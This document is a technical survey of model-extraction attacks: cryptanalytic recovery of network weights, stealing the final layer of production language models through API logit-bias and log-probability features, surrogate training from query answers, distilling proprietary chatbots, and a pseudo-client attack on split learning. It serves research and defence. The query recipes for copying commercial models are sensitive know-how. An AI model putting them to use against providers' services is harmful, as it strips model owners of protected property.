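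Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks. They compared it to breaking a cipher by choosing inputs to work out the secret key. Once attackers have the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer as if it were the first. Deeper layers are harder because a bend can come from any layer, so attackers have to check whether several bends give consistent weights for the layer under attack. Also, about half the units in the previous layer are off for any given input, and attackers can't learn the weights attached to those units from that input, so they have to combine partial results from many inputs.

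Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines each recovered layer before recovering the next. They still assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numerical input and sees the raw output. They also assumed that the victim model uses 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits, because coarser rounding can hide the tiny differences between outputs that the attack depends on.

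Later work has relaxed some of these requirements, but precision remains a problem. Earlier attacks failed beyond the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) traced this failure to specific weaknesses in the method and corrected them, but rounding errors remained the main limit on recovering a deep network end to end. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) recovered weights to between 8 and 10 decimal places, again assuming that the victim models used 64-bit arithmetic.

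### Recovery from hard labels

An attacker who sees only hard labels cannot measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer changes, for example from fox to dog. In a ReLU network, this surface is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker works out the hidden units' weights from the angles of the pieces.

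Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first attack of this kind and reported extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), the attack had worked only on networks with up to four hidden units, despite the large parameter count, and its running time grew exponentially. That paper introduced a method whose running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

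*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found an exception. A unit that is on for almost every input produces almost no bends, and finding a bend becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ignoring even one such unit can stop the attack. The paper proposes recovering the unit's weights from bends in the next layer.

Recovering the signs was another obstacle. The 2024 method needed between 100 and 1,000 points on the boundary for each unit, and its tests on trained networks used the victim's internal values, which a real attacker would not have. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) compares the directions of the flat pieces of the boundary on either side of each bend. With 50 points per unit, this method recovered 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers.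 The paper also reports carrying out the whole attack on smaller trained networks using only labels. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves sign recovery by using the directions of the boundary's pieces.

The table shows the scale of the main results. All the networks are small classifiers or test networks.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | Match with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | logits | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | same label on 99.98% of test images |
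| Carlini and colleagues | one raw output | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | output within about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | one raw output | 3 hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | output within about $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Ito and colleagues | hard labels | 6 hidden layers, about 14,000 parameters | same label on over 98% of random inputs |

The copy in the last result is weaker than the others because it is only close to functionally equivalent. The 98% was measured on lists of random numbers, so it does not give the surrogate's fidelity on real pictures.

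### The last layer of a language model

Attacks that start at the input have not scaled to commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started at the other end. A language model's last hidden layer produces a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the layer's width, and a final matrix $W$ turns them into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

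$$\text{logits} = W \cdot g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is now the last hidden layer's output for the prompt $x$. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. One version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. The logits therefore cannot vary freely, because everything in them comes from the smaller list.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. Its matrix turns hidden values $a$ and $b$ into the logits $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ a-b)$. The attacker sees only the logits:

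| Prompt | Hidden values (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5, −5 |

The third list of logits is twice the second minus the first. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, so the attacker learns that the width is 2. On a real model, the attacker collects logits for more than $h$ prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent. Rounding makes the count slightly inexact, so the researchers look for the point where the remaining variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding errors. This gave the true width to within one on five of the six public models they tested.

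The same logits reveal $W$ up to a linear transformation. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$, a model with final matrix $WG$ and hidden values $G^{-1}g(x)$ produces identical logits, so the attacker cannot tell which $G$ applies. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how a refinement narrows $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, using the fact that a language model usually rescales its last hidden values to a fixed length.

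Commercial services did not show customers the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers steer the output by adding a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log probability and the bias from a biased token's log probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original logits. Repeating this for other tokens recovers as much of the list as the attacker needs.

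With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not extracted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

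OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defences that include removing the bias feature, or refusing queries that combine it with log probabilities. The second defence makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who can set biases but sees no probabilities can adjust a token's bias until the model just starts to choose that token, which reveals its logit relative to the others. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the attacker also saw the top five log probabilities.

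The stolen layer, the model's final matrix, holds only about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters in the largest LLaMA tested, or 0.4%. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for it, although its width gives a competitor some idea of the whole model's size.

### Language models of low rank

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) asked when an attacker could provably copy a language model's whole behaviour. Their attacker submits the beginning of a text and receives a randomly sampled continuation, but no logits or probabilities.

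A language model can be described by a table with a row for every possible continuation and a column for every possible beginning. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank at most $S$ if, wherever the text is split, every column is a combination of the same $S$ or fewer columns. Suppose a model is always in either a formal or a casual state, and a beginning affects what follows only through the chance that it leaves the model in the formal state. If that chance is 30%, the beginning's column is 0.3 times the column for the formal state plus 0.7 times the column for the casual state, so the rank is at most 2. This is a hidden Markov model, an early type of language model, and any such model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$.

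For each position in the text, the algorithm finds a small set of reference beginnings and learns to express the others as combinations of them. It then generates text one token at a time by updating the combination, which it corrects at every step because small errors would otherwise compound. Liu and Moitra proved that the algorithm can approximate the victim's distribution over texts to any desired precision. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the precision required. The attacker ends up with a surrogate that behaves like the victim but doesn't have its parameters.

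The theorem covers every low-rank model, but it does not show that commercial language models have low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built similar tables from logits instead of probabilities and found that low-rank tables approximate them well for a wide range of modern models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an efficient method for learning models with this property, but an attacker would need access to logits, which providers have restricted. A polynomial number of queries can also be far too many. If the number grew with the cube of the vocabulary size, a 100,000-token vocabulary would require on the order of $10^{15}$ queries.

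### Why a whole frontier model remains out of reach

The methods for ReLU networks depend on conditions that large language models do not meet, as Carlini and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper. A language model takes tokens as inputs, so an attacker cannot change an input by a millionth and measure the slope. Its units often follow smooth curves with no sharp bends. It also has other components, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. Its outputs have limited precision. Language models are also far larger, and Llama 3 405B has about a million times as many parameters as the 400,000-parameter networks of Jagielski and colleagues. The last-layer attack avoids these problems only because the final step is linear, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the non-linear layers before it.

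Researchers have partly overcome some of these obstacles in laboratory tests. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) recovered the parameters of single transformer blocks, the repeated unit from which language models are built. The recovered blocks' outputs had relative errors of at most 0.8%, even in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format. However, the blocks were synthetic, and a deployed model stacks many blocks, so customers see only the final result.

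## Training a surrogate from a victim's answers

An attacker who cannot calculate a victim model's parameters can still train a surrogate on the victim's answers. Most attacks of this kind run in a loop: the attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the victim, trains the surrogate on the answers, measures how well the two models agree, and uses the result to choose more inputs.

Suppose a company wants to copy the wildlife-camera classifier. It needs photographs but not labels, because it can use the victim's answers as labels. Photographs from similar cameras would work best, but someone has to collect them, while random photographs from the web cost almost nothing.

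The company then pays for the answers. Image-recognition services charged about $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries when Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) wrote *Knockoff Nets*, so 60,000 photographs would have cost $60 to $120.

The company picks an architecture for the surrogate and usually starts from a network that someone else has already trained on a large public dataset. Training takes computing time but no further queries, so the company can train several surrogates on the same answers and keep the best.

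Measuring agreement takes queries, because the company has to hold some answers back from training. The held-back photographs should resemble the ones customers will submit, or the measurement will be misleading. Orekondy and colleagues had no access to the test data of the commercial service they attacked, so they built test sets from its answers on about 5,000 images and screened them by hand.

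If the surrogate confuses dogs with deer, the company can spend its next queries on pictures of those animals. Many attackers skip this step and submit all their inputs in one batch, which is simpler and sometimes works nearly as well.

### Substitutes for preparing adversarial inputs

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the loop to train a surrogate, which they called a substitute, and prepare adversarial examples. Their main victim was a handwritten-digit classifier with about 95% accuracy, which the online service MetaMind had trained on 50,000 images the researchers uploaded. MetaMind kept the architecture and parameters private and returned only hard labels.

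The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the victim label them, and trained a first substitute. They then made a variant of each image. For every pixel, they calculated whether brightening it would raise or lower the substitute's score for the victim's label, and moved the pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raised the score. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 became 0.6 or 0.4. If $S_r$ is the set of images after $r$ rounds, the next set is

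$$S_{r+1} = S_r \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, g_{f(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_r \,\big\},$$

where $g_{f(x)}$ is the substitute's score for the label that the victim $f$ gave, and $\lambda$ is the step of 0.1. These variants lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the victim's labels for them help to locate its decision boundary. The gradients come from the substitute, so computing them takes no queries. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

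The set doubles in each round, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also found that they could slow this growth by making variants of only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in the later rounds. For example, three full rounds followed by three rounds of 400 new images each would produce a total of 2,000.

The final substitute classified 67% of test digits correctly, and another that started from 150 standard test images reached 81%. Neither would make a good rival product, but adversarial examples prepared on them, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, made the victim err 79% and 84% of the time, respectively. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute that was 60% accurate fooled the victim about as often as, or more often than, examples from substitutes that were 71% accurate. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise reports that surrogates built to prepare adversarial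 examples are much less accurate than those from other attacks.

When Papernot and colleagues tested nine substitute architectures, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the victim ranged from 43% to 76%. They concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but this range is less reassuring for an attacker than their conclusion suggests.

### Unrelated images

The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* wants a rival product but does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its output classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims and queried each with 60,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on each victim's test images. The third column gives the accuracy of surrogates trained on the victim's answers to its own training images.

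| Victim's task | Victim | Surrogate, victim's training images | Surrogate, random ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

ImageNet's categories cover only about 1% of the bird species, so the surrogate learned to recognise most of them from the probabilities the victim gave to pictures of other things. The same effect let Hinton and colleagues' student model recognise a digit it had never seen.

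These tests favored the attacker, though, because the victim and surrogate had the same architecture and both started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examines the attack and lists a pretrained starting model and a complete set of probabilities from the victim among the attack's assumptions.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested an adaptive strategy that learns which categories of image to submit. It can favour images on which the victim is confident, images that spread the answers over many classes, and images for which the surrogate's answers still differ from the victim's. When the attacker's collection included the victim's training images among 2.2 million others, the bird surrogate reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries, while random choice needed 60,000. With unrelated collections, the gain was small, and on the eye-disease classifier the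 adaptive strategy did worse than random choice with ImageNet images. That victim was confident about every image, so its confidence could not be used to identify the relevant ones.

Choosing images on which the victim was uncertain also worked poorly, although this is common when people pay human labellers. The victim was often uncertain because the image was unrelated to the task.

The researchers then copied a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, spending $30 on queries. This time they used pictures of faces, because the service returned nothing for other images. The surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. The method is still a standard attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one.

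Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that extraction can work poorly when the query images are too unlike the victim's training data. Their victim was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and querying it with CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source, produced a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. The best surrogate reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. The attacker's images apparently need to be varied enough to exercise the features that the victim relies on.

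### Nonsense text

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* that an attacker can train a surrogate of a language classifier with queries that don't make sense. One set of queries consisted of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and another used real Wikipedia text. The victims were versions of BERT, Google's publicly released language model, each fine-tuned for one task. The attacker also started from BERT.

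Queries for tasks with two-part inputs needed a little more structure. To copy a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. To copy a model that finds answers in a passage, they made questions from words in the passage, with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia text |
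|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative opinion | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

The third task uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. The result for yes-or-no questions is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, raised the surrogate's score to 72.7%.

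In other cases, extra queries soon made little difference. With Wikipedia text, the opinion surrogate reached 89.6% using a tenth of the original number of queries and 91.4% using ten times the original number.

The surrogate started with BERT's knowledge of language and had to learn only the task from the victim, which helps explain why such poor queries were enough. Krishna and colleagues confirmed that extraction is easier when the attacker starts from a pretrained model.

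Many of the answers to nonsense questions were also arbitrary. Five question-answering models that differed only in their random starting conditions agreed closely on real questions (90.4 F1) but much less on questions made of random words (41.2 F1). The surrogates were useful copies because they performed well on real questions, but they often disagreed with the victim on new nonsense questions, so they were far from functionally equivalent to it.

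### Queries from a generator

Truong and colleagues removed the need to find any inputs. In their attack, a third network, the generator $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker sends the image to the victim and the surrogate, then trains the surrogate to reduce their disagreement and the generator to increase it:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_i \big|v_i(G(z)) - s_i(G(z))\big|\Big].$$

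Here $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the logits of the victim and the surrogate. Once the surrogate matches the victim on one kind of image, the two models no longer disagree much on it, so training pushes the generator towards another kind. The objective does not reward images for looking real.

Most services return probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an additive constant. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the attacker can remove the constant by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of those logarithms. For example, probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 have logarithms of about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and subtracting their mean of −2.14 gives logits of 2, 0 and −2.

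Training the generator is harder. The attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed, and that depends partly on the victim's hidden parameters. The attacker therefore measures it by sending the victim the same image with a tiny change. For an image of $d$ numbers and $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, the estimated gradient of the disagreement $L$ is

$$\widehat{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i .$$

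Suppose an image has only two pixels and the true gradient of the disagreement is (2, 1), which the attacker cannot see. A step of 0.001 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the disagreement by 0.002, a slope of 2. The estimate from this one direction is $2 \times 2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or (2.4, 3.2). This estimate is poor, but moving the image that way still increases the disagreement.

The attacker knows the generator's parameters, so ordinary training methods can carry this estimate from the image back to them. Estimating gradients for the image takes far fewer queries than estimating them for the generator's millions of parameters. *MAZE* (2020), another data-free attack, also estimates gradients this way.

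Truong and colleagues found that poor estimates were good enough. With one direction per estimate, their surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries, while with ten directions it took 20 million. More directions give better estimates but leave fewer queries for training the surrogate. The sign of the estimate does matter, since accuracy never rose above 20% when they reversed it at random half the time.

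On images of house numbers, the surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries, compared with the victim's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.1% with 20 million queries, compared with the victim's 95.5%. At $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, 20 million would cost $20,000 to $40,000, so an attacker who already has a reasonable set of photographs has little reason to pay for this attack. It makes more sense when the victim's training data is rare, or when the model runs on the attacker's own device and queries are free.

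Those budgets also exclude the queries used to tune the attack. Truong and colleagues found signs that results depend on tuning. When they rebuilt *MAZE* from its description, they got 45.6% on CIFAR-10, below the published figure.

### What hiding the scores changes

With 256 classes, a soft label gives the attacker 255 independent numbers per query, while a hard label only names one class. Orekondy and colleagues tested several ways of withholding this information on the classifier of 256 kinds of object:

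| What the victim returns | Share of the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard label only | 76% to 84% |
| Top two scores | 91% |
| Top five scores | 96% |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

Rounding removes the very small probabilities, so these evidently contributed little to the surrogate's training here. Hard labels clearly hurt the surrogate, probably because the query images were unrelated to the victim's task. When a bird classifier has to name a species for a photograph of a kitchen, the name alone is nearly meaningless.

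Krishna and colleagues found that training on hard labels instead of probabilities lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three tasks. Those tasks had only two or three classes, so the probabilities could add little information. Oliynyk and colleagues also made close copies from hard labels alone, using well-matched photographs on a task with ten classes. Hiding the probabilities therefore helps an owner most when the task has many classes and the attacker has poor inputs.

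The effect of returning only labels also depends on the attack method. Papernot and colleagues' attack needs only labels because it computes gradients on the substitute model. Truong and colleagues' gradient estimate would fail with labels alone, because changing an image by 0.001 almost never changes its label. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes later attacks that don't need this estimate, including one that works with labels alone. The label-only attack starts from artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, so it is not entirely data-free.

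### Copying a model that writes text

When the victim is a language model that writes text, the attacker chooses prompts and records whole answers. The surrogate usually starts as a capable language model that already contains much of the victim's knowledge. Training it simply to imitate the recorded answers is called sequence-level distillation.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that training a surrogate to reproduce recorded answers suits modern victims poorly. Developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. A recorded answer is only one of many that the victim might have given, and a surrogate that sees few answers may memorise their wording.

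Their method, LoRD, gives the surrogate preferences without asking the victim for any. Suppose the victim translates a sentence as "The meeting was postponed". The surrogate writes two versions of its own, "They put off the meeting" and "The meeting was cancelled". As training moves the surrogate towards the victim's answer, its probability for the first version rises from 2% to 3%, while its probability for the second falls. LoRD therefore treats the first as the preferred answer $y^+$ and the second as the rejected answer $y^-$. With $\hat{y}$ for the victim's answer, the core of the loss is

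$$L = -\ln\frac{g(y^+ \mid x)}{g(y^- \mid x)} \;-\; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\ln\frac{g(\hat{y} \mid x)}{g(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term widens the gap between the surrogate's own two answers. The second keeps the surrogate close to the victim's answer, and the clipping limits that term's influence. If neither of the surrogate's answers is good enough, which is common early in training, the victim's answer replaces $y^+$. The victim answers each prompt only once.

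Liang and colleagues used Meta's Llama3-8B to copy OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on particular tasks.

| Task and number of queries | Victim | Llama3-8B at the start | After plain imitation | After LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, 16 (BLEU) | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Finnish to English, 16 (BLEU) | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Physical common sense, 64 (accuracy) | 82.8% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
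| Questions that invite common errors, 64 (accuracy) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% |

LoRD's advantage over plain imitation is modest, and on summarisation there was no significant difference. Liang and colleagues argue that all these methods would reach the same result with enough samples, so LoRD's benefit is that it needs fewer queries. Access to the victim's probabilities did not help on physical common sense, where the score with access was 75.9%.

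Sixteen translations more than doubled Llama3-8B's score, but so few examples cannot have taught it Czech. The model must already have learned much of the language, and the examples probably showed it what kind of output the test required.

### Whether imitation transfers ability or style

In early 2023, many developers believed that imitation could cheaply bring public models close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning public models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so the researchers did not have to query ChatGPT for it.

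In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best surrogate's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on this broad mix of conversations did not improve the surrogates on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and sometimes made them worse. In one example, a surrogate explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

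The researchers measured how closely the surrogates' answers resembled ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the surrogate with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The surrogates also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. This is useful to a developer who wants to avoid paying people to write examples of good behaviour, but it does not make the model more knowledgeable.

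Imitating one skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues used ten example questions about facts in Wikipedia to prompt ChatGPT to generate 6,000 more, with answers. The table gives scores on a standard test of such questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| LLaMA model | No imitation | Broad conversations | 6,000 targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
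| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With targeted questions, the larger model closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. A larger starting model also helped far more than extra conversations. Gudibande and colleagues took this as evidence that a model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them.

Distillation from reasoning traces has since provided much better evidence for the other side of the debate. Most of the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 contained worked reasoning. In the company's 2025 paper on R1, a Qwen student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used none of R1's text. The answers to these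 problems are whole numbers, so a confident tone could not have raised the score.

The two findings can be reconciled. DeepSeek's examples concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and targeted imitation had already worked in 2023. The Qwen model also started out much stronger than the 2023 models. The content of the examples probably mattered too. An ordinary answer to a factual question gives the surrogate that one fact, while a worked solution demonstrates steps it can reuse on other problems, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. These habits are partly style, but they also improve the surrogate's answers in mathematics.

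The evidence is less clear on whether traces create new ability or bring out ability the student already had from pretraining. The reinforcement-learning comparison shows that R1's text added something that this amount of practice alone did not. It doesn't show that the student would do as well on subjects its pretraining had barely covered, and it doesn't overturn the 2023 result on factual knowledge.

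DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could collect every trace. An outsider can repeat the method only if the victim's traces are visible or the outsider can get around whatever hides them, for instance through a flaw like the one Xint found at OpenAI.

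## The pseudo-client attack on split learning

The attacks described so far all depend on the victim model's outputs for inputs the attacker knows. A server in split learning doesn't have these input-output pairs, because it receives the client's features without the inputs that produced them. Gao and Zhang showed that the server can still build a working replacement for the client's layers, because it holds the other part of the network and took part in training it.

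### Sharing one network between two parties

Suppose a hospital has thousands of labelled scans but little computing power, and a technology company has the computing power but few scans. They agree to train a network that detects a disease. The hospital runs the first few layers, $F_c$, and the company's server runs the rest, $F_s$, so the whole model computes $F_s(F_c(x))$ for a scan $x$. Each training step goes as follows:

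1. The hospital runs a batch of scans through $F_c$ and sends the server the smashed data and the labels.
2. The server runs the smashed data through $F_s$ and measures the error.
3. The server calculates the gradients, sends the hospital the one for the smashed data, and updates its own layers.
4. The hospital uses that gradient to update $F_c$.

The scans never leave the hospital, and neither party sees the other's parameters. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) lists keeping each party's model confidential as a main goal of split learning, along with keeping raw data private, matching the accuracy of an undivided network and sparing the client most of the computation.

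This is the two-part form, and there are two common variants.

| Form | What the client holds | What the client sends | Who computes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | first layers | smashed data and labels | server |
| Multi-client | first layers, which the clients train in turn | smashed data and labels | server |
| U-shaped | first and last layers | smashed data, and gradients for the server's layers | client |

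In the multi-client form, each client starts from the parameters the previous one reached. As Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) point out in *UnSplit*, the server then receives what it would receive from a single client holding all the data, so an attack on one client should work on several. Gao and Zhang make the same argument and report no separate multi-client experiments. The U-shaped form is for clients whose labels, such as a hospital's diagnoses, are also private.

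The finished model needs both parties' layers to make a prediction, so the company depends on the hospital for every new scan. In the business Gao and Zhang imagine, this dependence, which a good pseudo-client would end, secures the hospital's share of the revenue.

### What the server knows

Gao and Zhang assume a semi-honest server, which follows the training protocol but tries to learn what it can from the process. In addition to having its small labelled dataset, the server knows the task and the input and output formats, but not the structure of the client's layers. It uses the same optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) as the client, which is the default in split learning. It cannot run its own examples through the client's layers, because the client would notice.

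An earlier attack on split learning, described in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), requires a malicious server. The server sends false gradients that steer the client's layers towards features from which it can recover the private inputs. The paper calls this split learning's most pervasive vulnerability. However, the false gradients ruin the joint model and leave no useful client layers to copy. The client can also detect the attack. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran it against a detector that checks how similar the returned gradients are. The detector flagged the server early enough to stop the training while the recovered pictures were still poor.

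The *UnSplit* attack leaves the training alone, but its server must know the architecture of the client's layers. It has no examples, so it has to guess both the private input and the client's parameters. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the guessed picture and $\tilde{F}_c$ for a copy of the client's layers with guessed parameters. The server starts from random guesses and tries to reduce

$$\big\|\tilde{F}_c(\tilde{x}) - F_c(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x}),$$

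where $F_c(x)$ is the smashed data it received. The second term measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, since real pictures are mostly smooth. The server adjusts the picture while holding the parameters fixed, then adjusts the parameters while holding the picture fixed, and repeats. Many combinations of picture and parameters produce nearly the same features, so the search can easily settle on a wrong one, especially when the client has several layers.

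### Training through the finished server layers

The simpler of Gao and Zhang's two algorithms, Vanilla-PCAT, begins after ordinary split learning has ended. The server keeps its trained layers fixed, puts an untrained pseudo-client $\tilde{f}_c$ in front of them, and runs its own examples through both. It compares the predictions with the true labels, passes the gradient back through its layers, and updates only the pseudo-client. The objective is the ordinary task loss $\ell$ over the server's small dataset $D$:

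$$\min_{\tilde{f}_c} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(F_s(\tilde{f}_c(x)),\, y\big).$$

The formula contains no smashed data and no outputs from the real client. The information about the client comes from $F_s$, which has been trained to process the client's features.

In a small example, the server part receives two features, $a$ and $b$, and computes logits of $2a-b$ for fox and $2b-a$ for dog. The real client has learned to send (3, 0) for foxes and (0, 3) for dogs. The server runs one of its own fox photographs through the untrained pseudo-client and gets (1, 2). The logits are 0 for fox and 3 for dog, so the prediction is wrong, and the gradient of the loss is −2.86 for $a$ and 2.86 for $b$. A step of 0.5 against the gradient would move the features to (2.43, 0.57), much closer to what the real client sends for a fox. The server therefore changes the pseudo-client's parameters to move its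 output in that direction.

If the server also updated its own layers on its few examples, those layers could gradually lose what they had learned from the client's large dataset. With the layers fixed, the few examples are needed only to train the pseudo-client to produce suitable features.

Gao and Zhang tested this on MNIST with ten images, one of each digit. A complete network trained on those ten images alone was 51.33% accurate, and Vanilla-PCAT reached 83.05%. The joint model, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.18%.

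### Training alongside the real client

The server also has access to every earlier version of its own layers, and the full attack uses them. Gao and Zhang first tried the idea on a complete model, training the surrogate on 100 MNIST images. The surrogate reached 73.52% accuracy when trained on the true labels, 82.06% when distilled from the finished victim, and 88.44% when distilled from the victim while it was still training. Jin and colleagues had found a similar benefit when they trained a student on successive saved copies of its teacher.

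In PCAT, the server creates the pseudo-client before split learning starts and adds its own work to each training step:

1. The real client sends its smashed data and labels as usual.
2. The server picks examples with the same labels from its own dataset and runs them through the pseudo-client.
3. It runs the real and the pseudo-client's features separately through the current version of its layers and calculates a loss for each.
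4. It uses the real client's loss to update its own layers and to calculate the gradient it sends back.
5. It uses the other loss to update the pseudo-client and nothing else.

With the same ten MNIST images, this raised accuracy from 83.05% to 90.7%.

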